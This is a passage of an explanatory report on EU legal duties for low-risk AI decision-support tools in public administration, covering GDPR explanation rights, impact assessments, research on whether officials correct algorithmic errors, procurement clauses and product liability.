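If Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

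The Court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a town could tell a taxi driver that two unpaid fines raised the score from 0.3 to 0.7, and that it examines applications scoring above 0.5 more strictly. The driver could then point out that one of the fines belonged to someone else.

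A company cannot avoid this duty just by claiming that the information is a trade secret. It has to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An office that buys a scoring tool should therefore make sure the contract gives it the information it needs for an explanation. With a black-box system, the office may also need a way to test how the result changes when it alters one fact, though such a test does not always reliably explain how the system works.

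The right to an explanation of the tool's logic is less certain if a case handler genuinely makes the decision. The applicant can still request a copy of their personal data, which should include the score. But Article 15 of the GDPR clearly requires an explanation of the logic only for automated decisions under Article 22. The AI Act's right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so an applicant assessed with the help of a low-risk tool may have to rely on the administrative duty to give reasons.

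### When an impact assessment is due

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller, here usually the public office, must carry it out even if a vendor developed the tool. The assessment covers the processing, whether it is necessary and proportionate, the risks, and the measures against them. This threshold is separate from the AI Act's high-risk class, so a tool that is low-risk under the Act may still need the assessment. The AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only for certain high-risk systems.

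Article 35(3) always requires an impact assessment in three situations. One is a systematic and extensive evaluation of people, based on automated processing, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike Article 22, this provision is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a tool that scores every taxi licence applicant could require an assessment even if case handlers review each score carefully.

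Guidelines by the European data protection authorities add nine criteria for other situations, including scoring, sensitive data, vulnerable people, large scale and innovative technology. In most cases, processing that meets two of these criteria needs an assessment. The parking assistant summarises doctors' letters, which contain health data about people who may depend on the permit, so the town should assume that it needs an assessment even with only 300 applications a year. A tool that sorts companies' building plans by district probably would not need one. National data protection authorities also publish lists of processing that always requires an assessment, and the office has to check its own country's list.

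Testing a low-risk tool for bias is voluntary under the AI Act, but using sensitive data for the test is subject to compulsory conditions. If the town wants to find out whether its taxi score disadvantages an ethnic group, Article 4a allows it to process data on ethnicity only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The town must restrict access to the data, record why the processing was strictly necessary, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also not let "other parties" access the data. It is unclear from the article whether this excludes a vendor that tests the tool on the town's behalf, so the town should clarify this before it sends any data.

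### Facts, hearing and reasons

Administrative law applies to the decision, whatever software the office used. The rules are mainly national, but national authorities must also follow the general principles of EU law when they apply EU law. Three duties are especially relevant to decision support.

The authority has to investigate the facts. Under German law, it must consider all the circumstances that matter in the individual case, including those that favour the applicant. A case handler who reads only a summary can breach this duty if the summary leaves out, for example, that the applicant cannot leave her bed two days a week. The duty applies even if the AI Act exempts the summary tool from its high-risk rules.

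The authority often has to hear the person before it decides against them, though national laws differ on when rejecting an application requires a hearing. A hearing is useful only if the person knows which facts the authority plans to use. Suppose the tool counted someone else's fine against a taxi driver. The driver can correct the mistake if the town names the fine and its date, but not if it mentions only "doubts about reliability".

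The authority also has to give reasons. "The system calculated a risk of 0.82" is not an adequate reason for refusing a licence, because it states neither a fact about the driver nor a legal condition that the driver fails to meet. An older exception in German procedural law lets an authority omit reasons when it issues decisions with the help of automatic equipment, unless the circumstances of the case call for them, as they normally would when a refusal rests on a disputed risk score.

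Dutch courts have applied these principles to decision-support software. In May 2017 the Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, ruled on permits for livestock farms near protected nature areas. The authorities had used a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen the farms would deposit there. The court warned that partly automated decisions can become a "black box" for the people affected, who then cannot check how the authority reached the result. It therefore required the authorities to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program fully, in good time and on their own initiative.

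The Dutch Supreme Court took a similar approach in August 2018, in a dispute over a municipal property tax valuation. It held that if a decision results wholly or partly from an automated process, the authority must make its choices, data and assumptions transparent and verifiable for anyone who wants to contest them. Otherwise the citizen and the authority are not on an equal footing in court. Neither ruling depended on whether the software was AI or whether the decision was fully automated.

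These rulings give citizens more than Article 50 does, but they concern software whose assumptions the authority can list. An office that uses a language model to summarise medical reports can disclose the model's instructions, the source documents and the test results, but it usually cannot trace why the model omitted a particular sentence. The best remedy then is for the official to decide again from the original reports.

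Administrative law also depends heavily on somebody challenging a decision. A case handler may refuse an application because of a score and then give a separate, valid reason in the letter. A court that reviews only the stated reason may never learn about the score. If a tax office's model selects a return for closer checks and the auditor finds nothing wrong, the taxpayer may have no adverse decision to appeal, even after spending weeks collecting receipts.

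## Whether officials correct the tools that advise them

Administrative law requires officials to investigate the facts and give reasons, which assumes that they will notice when a tool is wrong. Many offices make the same assumption when they call an advisory tool low-risk, although an official's involvement does not decide a tool's class under the AI Act. Researchers have used experiments and agency records to test whether officials notice these errors. Most of this work concerns tools that produce scores or recommendations, so it applies less directly to tools that translate or summarise.

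### What review does to an error rate

Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases a year with a tool that gives a wrong output in 5% of them, or 500 cases. If case handlers catch 30% of the errors, they correct 150 and leave 350. The office can still truthfully state that a person checked every case, including the 350 with uncorrected errors.

This calculation overstates the benefit of review if case handlers sometimes change correct outputs, because it assumes that they never do. If they wrongly change 2% of the 9,500 outputs the tool got right, they add 190 errors, and the office ends up with 540 wrong results, compared with 500 if it had accepted every output. With these figures, review stops reducing errors once case handlers wrongly change about 1.6% of the correct outputs (150 / 9,500).

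| Tool's error rate | Share of errors caught | Share of correct outputs wrongly changed | Wrong results in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 500 |
| 5% | 30% | 0% | 350 |
| 5% | 30% | 2% | 540 |
| 4% | 10% | 0% | 360 |

This does not determine whether the office should use the tool. If the same case handlers would get 6% of cases wrong without it, they would make 600 errors, so even 540 errors with the tool would be an improvement. But officials can make fewer errors with a tool even if they are poor at correcting it, and only their ability to correct it matters when an office cites human review as a safeguard.

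### Automation bias and selective adherence

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) divides automation bias into omission and commission errors. A case handler makes an omission error by missing a problem because the tool raised no alert, and a commission error by following wrong advice despite evidence against it. Selective adherence is a different failing, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

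Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for commission errors and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. However, this result only compares the two sources, and participants may still have followed bad advice from either.

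The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If this plausible explanation is right, the alertness may fade, and civil servants in other countries may never have had it.

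Selective adherence would matter for a low-risk tool even if the average catch rate looked acceptable. Suppose that 250 of the 500 errors count against applicants from a stigmatised minority and 250 against everyone else. If case handlers catch 10% of the errors against the minority and 50% of the others, they catch 30% overall but leave 225 errors against the minority and 125 against everyone else. Their review has then created a disparity that was not in the tool's output.

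*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. This is somewhat reassuring for an office that relies on experienced staff to correct a tool, since officers with sound judgement would tend to reject faulty recommendations. But the office cannot also expect the tool to correct its staff, because prejudiced officers would tend to reject fair recommendations.

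### Professionals with a discriminatory tool

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers stop discrimination that comes from the tool itself. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which began with 528 people in Italy and Germany. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a borrowed sum to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well a person would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" models left both out.

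The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to make 12 choices each between two applicants. About a third chose alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. They could earn more by choosing applicants who had performed well. The screen showed how each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade, and the researchers warned users of the generic models that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

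The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice, but followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. The advice still changed the overall results. Professionals without AI favoured women and Germans. Those advised by the fair models no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans, while those advised by the generic models, which favoured men and Germans, discriminated against women and Italians.

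Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals constantly disagreed with the tool, but its discrimination still affected their decisions, so disagreement does not prove good oversight. Most of them would also have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever model it came from, so their corrections tended to make the choices less accurate. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

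It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a public office. The participants worked in the private sector and chose between strangers on the basis of six characteristics, with no file to read. A licensing official applies statutory conditions, which give firmer grounds for rejecting a recommendation. The follow-up interviews suggest that such grounds matter. The 13 professionals interviewed wanted better guidance on when to override the tool, and saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, even above their own view of fairness. An office that gives staff a score without telling them what would justify ignoring it probably leaves them in a similar position.

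Other recruitment experiments found stronger effects. In one from the University of Washington, participants picked three of five candidates for an interview, using neutral, moderately biased or severely biased AI suggestions. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a trade magazine article, reports that their choices reflected the bias in the suggestions. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had no reason in the applications to reject a biased suggestion. Likewise, tax auditors choosing between a hundred similar returns may have no reason to overrule a model's ranking, even if it is unfair.

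A better tool can also make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters recommendations of varying quality while they reviewed nearly 8,000 CVs. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. As the last row of the table shows, if a vendor reduces a tool's error rate from 5% to 4%, but case handlers relax and catch 10% of the errors instead of 30%, the office has 360 wrong results instead of 350. An office that tested its reviewers when it bought the tool therefore can't assume they still catch as many errors after two years of mostly correct outputs.

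### The profiles that Polish job centres rarely changed

Polish job centres provide evidence from five years of ordinary work, whereas experiments last minutes or hours and participants know that someone is watching. Between 2014 and 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. People in the second profile could apply for a wide range of programmes, including training and subsidised jobs. Those in the third had no right to any regular programme, and the special programmes open to them hardly existed.

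A caseworker interviewed the person and filled in a 24-item questionnaire, though the system already held some of the answers. The software scored each answer from 0 to 8 points and used a formula to turn the points into a recommended profile. Caseworkers could change the profile, but *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that they did so in fewer than 4% of cases. Other researchers have reported a figure as low as 0.6%.

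The procedure is part of the explanation. Caseworkers had to justify changing the profile but not accepting it. With staff shortages and long queues, that alone could discourage a caseworker with mild doubts from making a change. Staff also knew little about how the tool worked, because the ministry kept the formula secret until a court treated it as public information.

However, the override rate misses caseworkers who influenced the profile earlier, through the answers they entered. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article by Jędrzej Niklas, reports that many caseworkers treated the computer as the one that decided, others used the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. A caseworker who chose a different answer to get a better profile would appear in the statistics as having agreed with the software.

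The override rate also does not show how many profiles were wrong, and it would be hard to say what a correct profile was. The law referred to help appropriate to a person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had calibrated the formula to put 60% of the unemployed in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. The ministry had not tried to estimate anyone's chances of finding work, so the score contained no prediction for a caseworker to check. A caseworker who thought a profile was unsuitable could still rely on what the person had said in the interview.

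In the invented office, case handlers who correct 150 errors and introduce 190 change 340 outputs, or 3.4%, while those who correct 150 and introduce none change 1.5%. Both rates are below 4%, yet review makes the results worse in the first case and better in the second. The Polish figure is good evidence that officials may almost never use their formal power to overrule a tool, but it cannot show whether using it more often would have helped.

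The Polish evidence also comes from a hand-coded tool that probably would not count as AI under the Act, although the same procedure could easily be used with a language model. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same tool, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shape how well frontline staff can oversee such a system. That finding fits the Polish record better than psychology alone does, since an office can change who has to justify what without changing anyone's cognitive biases.

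### What Dutch reviewers could not see

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax administration used a self-learning model from 2013 to score parents' applications for help with childcare costs. The model scored each application for the risk of errors, and staff manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the reviewers received no information about why an application had scored highly. They could not have found this out by being more diligent. One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

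A reviewer could check whether the papers in an application were in order, but could not tell from the file that a Dutch citizen with the same papers might have had a lower score and avoided the check. To find that out, someone would have had to compare many scores or look inside the model.

An unfair selection remains unfair even if officials review each selected file carefully. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 families, and 40 families in each group have an error in their application. The office reviews 300 families from one group and 100 from the other, and within each group the selection is no better than chance. Reviewers who never make a mistake will find about 12 errors in the first group and four in the second. Every finding is correct, but the first group appears to make three times as many errors, and a model trained on these results may select even more of its members next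 year.

The model was only part of the affair, because people also applied the law harshly. The tax administration demanded back a whole year's allowance over minor shortcomings, which left families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. A comparable model would now be high-risk, but a low-risk model that selects tax returns for an audit can leave officials equally uninformed if the auditor receives only a list of names without reasons. Showing the reasons would help the auditor notice an obvious factor such as nationality, but would help less with a postcode that acts as a proxy for it.

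### Tools that only prepare material

A summary contains no recommendation for the case handler to reject, so an omission error is more likely than a commission error.

Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested in 2025 whether language models summarise the same care needs differently for men and women. Rickman took the case notes of 617 older people from an English local authority and created a second version of each with the sex reversed. Several models summarised both versions, producing almost 30,000 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma mentioned physical and mental health problems more often and described them more directly in summaries about men, and tended to play down women's needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference.

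A social worker who reads a summary about Mrs Smith cannot see how the model would have described Mr Smith. The summary may contain no false statements, so comparing it with the notes might reveal only slightly gentle wording. As with the Dutch model, the unfairness becomes visible only when someone compares cases, and a case handler works on one at a time. Because Gemma and Llama 3 differ, the choice of model may also help women in care more than an instruction to read summaries critically.

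Rickman measured the wording of the summaries, not the decisions that followed. Social workers might read the original notes, or allow for the tone, and award the same number of care hours. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. For exempt summary tools, the study shows that this kind of bias can occur in a task that looks neutral, but not how often it leaves someone without a service.

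The set-up also matters for the simpler task of sorting text. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, much as an office sorts incoming letters by subject. Yorke compared eight reasonable set-ups of the same model, which differed, for instance, in whether the prompt contained examples or asked the model to reason first. Measured against human coders' labels, their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. Even when Yorke ran one set-up five times unchanged, 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once.

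Many offices have staff check only the uncertain outputs, which are identified by a score that the software derives from the model's probabilities. Yorke applied one such rule, with the same threshold, to eight set-ups. It would have sent 0.9% of outputs to a reviewer in one set-up and 41.0% in another, or 90 and 4,100 letters in an office that handles 10,000. An office could therefore almost eliminate human review, without anyone deciding to, by switching to a prompt that seems equally accurate. The score was also not a calibrated estimate of whether a label was right, and in some set-ups the procedure could take it from a point in the text before the model had given its final answer.

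Comparing several set-ups catches some errors but not those they share. On 191 questions, about 16% of the total, all eight set-ups agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' choice. Some of these may be matters of opinion, since coders can disagree about whether a question on hospital funding concerns health or public spending. Yorke tested no human reviewers, so the experiment cannot show how many wrong labels a person would have caught. It does show that with a preparatory tool, a technical setting can determine whether a person looks at all. The harm from a misfiled letter is usually a delay. It is greater if the office also uses the labels to decide which complaints deserve attention, because the two most common topics swapped places under three of the set-ups.

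### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green draws the stronger conclusion from research like this that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or adopted laws, and found three approaches. Some documents restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, some emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight.

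He argues that each fails for a different reason. A rule against solely automated decisions does not affect tools that already leave the final decision to a person, and an agency can avoid it by having someone approve whatever the tool recommends. Discretion does not help if people use it badly. US judges, for example, often override recommendations to release defendants, and they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were. Meaningful oversight is supposed to depend on reviewers who understand the tool and weigh all the evidence, but in several experiments explanations increased people's trust in wrong advice, and automation bias has persisted even after training.

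The second, political part of the argument is that when a law assumes a person will catch the errors, a tool that nobody would trust on its own becomes acceptable. If the tool causes harm, the blame falls on the caseworker who signed the decision, not on the managers who chose the tool or the vendors who built it. Green's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But if a score may only inform outcomes that a judge would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it.

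The argument applies to some tools that are exempt under Article 6(3). The exemption for summaries of medical reports relies partly on case handlers checking the originals, but no provision requires the provider to show that they do. If they don't, the expected check has helped to justify lighter rules without protecting the claimant.

Green's evidence is weaker for the political claim than for the psychological one. He studied the texts of policies and did not measure whether agencies adopt worse tools because of them. Without the oversight rules, some agencies might have used the same tools with no reviewer. He proposes that, before using a tool, an agency justify it in writing, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval. This seems reasonable for a score that affects a person's liberty, but it would be excessive for a tool that finds building regulations.

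### Where people did correct the machine

Some reviewers do catch errors. Green cites an evaluation of the child welfare score in Allegheny County, where a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Nobody had told staff about the fault, but they overrode many of the wrong scores and were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Staff and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

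Besides the score, the Allegheny staff knew what the caller had reported about the child and could look up the family's records, so an implausibly low score stood out. Making this judgement was also their job, and they were trained for it. However, the evaluation looked at only one kind of error, a fault that produced odd scores for particular families. Such a fault is easier to spot than a model that consistently rates poor families slightly too high.

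An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine adds that millions of users have easily spotted factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. This is true, but it covers only the errors that people noticed. The piece also reports an experiment in which participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even though they were told how the algorithm worked and used it over several rounds. Information may again explain the difference. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own town knows when the answer is wrong, while a participant who sees only a prediction has little to compare it with.

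If that explanation is right, the quality of human review depends more on what the official knows from other sources than on whether the tool advises or decides. A licensing official who has interviewed the taxi driver has a fair chance of noticing that the score wrongly includes someone else's fine. A colleague who works from a machine-written summary of the interview is much less likely to notice, even though the summary tool seems more harmless than the scoring tool.

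## Why providers adopt safeguards the Act does not require

Article 95 of the AI Act encourages providers to give low-risk tools many of the safeguards of high-risk ones. Under the article, the AI Office and the Member States must "encourage and facilitate" codes of conduct that apply some or all of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 to systems that are not high-risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 95*). These technical requirements include risk management, documentation, logging and human oversight. The quality management system and the conformity assessment are in other sections, so even a code that adopted all of Section 2 would require less than high-risk status does.

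Providers, deployers and organisations that represent them can all draw up codes of conduct. For example, an association of municipalities could write one for tools that assess permit applications. These codes are voluntary, so a provider needs its own reasons to adopt safeguards the Act does not require.

### The codes that exist

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a code of conduct expressly under Article 95. The closest scheme is the AI Pact, a set of pledges drafted by the Commission's AI Office and first signed by companies in September 2024. According to the European Commission, more than 230 companies have signed, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. Some signatories are closer to ordinary casework, such as cBrain, a Danish maker of case management software, and Smals, which provides IT to Belgian social security institutions. The pledges are for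 companies, and no municipality or benefit agency is on the list.

Each signatory of the EU AI Pact promises to adopt a strategy for governing AI, identify its systems that are likely to be high-risk, and promote AI literacy among its staff. Over half have promised more, such as human oversight, but none of these pledges is legally binding. A company can keep all three core promises without adding any safeguards to a low-risk tool, since the second concerns high-risk systems and the third overlaps with Article 4 on AI literacy.

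About 190 organisations had signed the voluntary code on marking AI-generated content by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. But the code helps companies comply with duties they already have under Article 50, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* page states that the code adds no obligations.

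### If the classification changes

A system may lose its low-risk classification because its provider adds a feature, as when the town's parking assistant starts proposing refusals, or because an office puts it to a new use. The classification may also change if the Commission's final guidelines treat an example differently from the draft, or if the Commission adds a use to Annex III by delegated act.

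The Commission could add a use to Annex III with little warning. Under Article 97, as amended, a delegated act can enter into force once the Parliament and the Council have had three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. The transitional rule for older systems may not apply. If a vendor launched a taxi licence tool in 2028, after the cut-off date, and the Commission added that use to the annex a year later, the vendor would have only whatever transition period the delegated act contained.

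Providers have most reason to adopt early the safeguards that they cannot add later. Past cases cannot be logged retroactively, and the reasons for a design choice are hard to recover once the developers have left. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, ran into this problem when they tried to assess EmoPy, open-source software that recognises emotions in faces, against a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. EmoPy no longer had an active development team. Its former lead developers answered some questions, but the researchers had to take everything else from existing documents. The study covers a single system that nobody had prepared for an assessment, so it illustrates the difficulty but does not measure how large it is.

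The value of keeping records early depends on how likely the system is to be reclassified as high-risk. Suppose a vendor can record its design choices and test results now for €3,000, or reconstruct them after a reclassification for €15,000. On cost alone, recording them now pays if the chance of reclassification is above 20% (3,000 / 15,000). A chance that high seems possible for a tool that summarises medical reports, because its exemption depends on a disputed example in a draft. The chance is much lower for a tool that sorts building files, so its vendor would need a reason other than cost to keep records early.

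### What public buyers can demand

A public buyer can make a safeguard compulsory by writing it into the contract. A Commission-supported community of public buyers has published model clauses for the parties to attach to their main agreement. The current version, dated February 2025, consists of clauses for high-risk systems, a lighter set for other systems, and a commentary. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carry a notice that they are a working document and do not reflect its official position.

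The commentary recommends the light clauses if a tool is not high-risk but could still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement*. A score for taxi licence applicants would be an obvious candidate. The European Commission's *Mallisopimuslausekkeet muiden kuin suuririskisten tekoälyjärjestelmien julkisia hankintoja varten* (2025), the Finnish version of the light clauses, include these duties for the supplier:

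- It must set up a risk management system before delivery and maintain it for the whole contract.
- It must test the tool before delivery, in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks.
- It must keep the logs under its control until the contract ends and then hand them over.
- It must help the office explain the tool's role in an individual decision, and supply the technical information needed to show how the tool produced a particular output.

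Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* lists what the light version omits: the quality management system, the conformity assessment, information for a register of AI systems, and the buyer's right to audit the supplier. The missing audit right may matter most to an office, which can ask the supplier for information that proves compliance but has no right under these clauses to send in its own expert. The office could copy the audit clause from the high-risk version.

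The light version is stricter by default on two points. The Oregon State Bar's comparison shows that helping to explain individual decisions and cooperating in a fundamental rights impact assessment are standard duties in the light clauses but optional in the high-risk ones. This may be because the Act itself provides for explanations and impact assessments for certain high-risk systems, while an office with a low-risk tool can rely only on its contract.

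The light clauses also define the intended purpose as the use the public body has in mind, whereas under the Act the provider determines it. An office should therefore describe the purpose carefully when it fills in the annexes. If it buys an assistant for drafting letters but gives the purpose as "assessing benefit claims", it has recorded a high-risk use in a contract meant for systems that are not high-risk.

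Slaughter and May question how many suppliers will accept such terms, because the clauses go beyond what the Act requires. They also note that, according to the clauses' own commentary, the approach may not always be proportionate. A town that needs 40 licences for a standard assistant will probably have to accept the vendor's terms, while a region that buys for 60 towns can negotiate.

The clauses also leave much of the detail to the buyer. The procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the high-risk version's article on accuracy and cybersecurity "an empty shell" because it refers to annexes that are blank or nearly blank. The light version also leaves the accuracy levels to an annex. Unless the town states there how many doctors' letters the tool may summarise wrongly, the supplier has promised little more than "appropriate"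 accuracy.

### Evidence for the authority's decision

An authority that has to give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court may need evidence that the vendor holds. Suppose a taxi driver challenges a licence refusal from March, and the court hears the case in November, after the vendor has changed the model twice. If nobody recorded the model version, the input data and the score, neither the authority nor the vendor can establish whether the score wrongly included another person's fine.

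The office may not need those records if the case handler looked up the fine and noted what she found. They matter most when she had no other source for what the tool reported, such as a summary of an interview she did not attend. The office has little to defend when a tool only corrects grammar in letters. The vendor has a commercial reason to keep records, since an office that loses in court because the vendor kept none is unlikely to renew the contract. But records can also show that the tool was wrong, so a vendor that expects disputes may prefer to keep few unless the contract requires more.

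### The new Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, whether or not it is AI. A person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving fault. However, the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and most harm from administrative tools is not among them.

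| Harm after a tool's error | Can it lead to a claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A driver loses income because the office wrongly refused a taxi licence | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| A score puts applicants from a minority at a disadvantage | Not by itself, because discrimination alone does not count |
| A person falls ill with depression after a false demand for repayment | Possibly, if the damage to psychological health is medically recognised |
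| An emergency call transcript omits "not breathing", and the patient dies | Possibly, because death and personal injury count |
| Software destroys an applicant's private photographs | Possibly, because the destruction of data not used for professional purposes counts |

Even in the last three situations, the claimant has to show a defect and a causal link. A vendor might argue that a wrong summary is information and not a product, since the directive's recitals exclude the content of digital files. The claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the summary. Courts will have to settle this. But when a defect and a third party's conduct together cause the damage, the directive does not let a vendor reduce its liability just because a case handler should have noticed the error.

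The rules on evidence give a vendor more reason to keep records. If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose its relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A vendor can use good test results to rebut such a presumption. Because a claimant can use records of unfixed errors as evidence, the directive gives vendors more reason to test and repair their products than to document them alone.

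A town that builds a tool for its own casework is probably not liable under the Product Liability Directive, because it does not put the tool into service in the course of a commercial activity. Anyone harmed by its decisions has to rely on national rules on state liability. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Product liability is therefore a weak reason for extra safeguards for most low-risk tools. It matters more for a vendor whose tool's errors could injure someone or make them ill.

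### One error in many files

A mistake in decision-support software can affect the cases of everyone who uses it. Suppose 50 case handlers divide 20,000 claims a year equally, and 400 of those claims come from separated parents who share custody. One case handler who misunderstands the rule on shared custody decides about eight of these claims wrongly. A tool that misstates the rule to all 50 may affect all 400, and if the vendor has 30 such customers, the mistake could affect 12,000.

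The same uniformity makes the error easier to repair. The vendor corrects the tool once, and the office can then reopen the affected claims if its logs show which ones involved shared custody. Without logs, it would have to search all 20,000 files or wait for complaints from parents, who rarely complain about an error they don't know about. This is perhaps the best reason to log and test a low-risk tool, because it holds whatever the law requires and whether or not anyone sues. It matters less when volume is low, since a town that handles 300 parking permits a year can reread every file in a few days.

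### Trust

The European Commission lists "building additional trust in AI technologies" among the benefits of the AI Pact. This claim is common. Experiments could test whether people trust an office more because its vendor signed a pledge or keeps technical documentation, but the available ones test something slightly different.

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave people descriptions of a refused visa and of suspected welfare fraud. The descriptions varied in whether the algorithm was open to inspection and whether the person received an explanation. Explanations increased trust more than openness did, and some of the added trust extended to the official who used the algorithm. The effects were not consistent across the two situations.

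These results support safeguards that applicants can see, such as a clear explanation of a refusal, but give little support to those that stay in the vendor's files. Trust is also a doubtful aim by itself. An office that uses a biased score would gain trust by explaining it persuasively, and applicants would be worse off if they then stopped challenging refusals.

### A provider that adopts the duties "regardless"

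Providers rarely publish their reasoning about rules that do not apply to them. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) is an exception. It describes a model for deciding which households receive humanitarian aid first when there is not enough for all. An aid organisation that ranks its own recipients normally falls outside point 5(a) because it is not acting for a public authority, but Nowak adopts the high-risk obligations "by design regardless", including human oversight and a fundamental rights impact assessment.

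Nowak's main reason for adopting voluntary safeguards is that a tool for ranking households has "the same harm profile whoever runs it". A family that receives no food suffers equally whether a ministry or a charity made the list. Nowak's other reason is that data collection for the model will continue while the high-risk rules are phased in, and designing for them now avoids rebuilding the system later. Nowak also cites Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair as grounds for a strict rule that the system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone.

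The first reason is persuasive, and it applies equally to a taxi licence tool that the legislature left off the list. The rule against rejection protects less than it seems to, because households at the end of the queue get nothing when the money runs out, even if no software rejected them. In tests on four household surveys with a limited budget, AllotNet's planner left out between 23% and 78% of the households with the most severe food insecurity, because it maximises the predicted benefit per dollar. Nowak reports this openly and does not treat human oversight as a guarantee.

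The example shows how one developer reasons, but it does not show whether the safeguards work. Nowak has trained the model only on synthetic data, and no households served by aid organisations depend on it yet. Promising an impact assessment is easy at that stage, but a vendor with paying customers and a deadline may decide differently.

### The cost for small suppliers and towns

The most common objection to voluntary safeguards is their cost. In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500 for the supplier, and human oversight would cost the user €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The Commission expected following a code of conduct for systems that are not high-risk to cost no more than this, and probably less.

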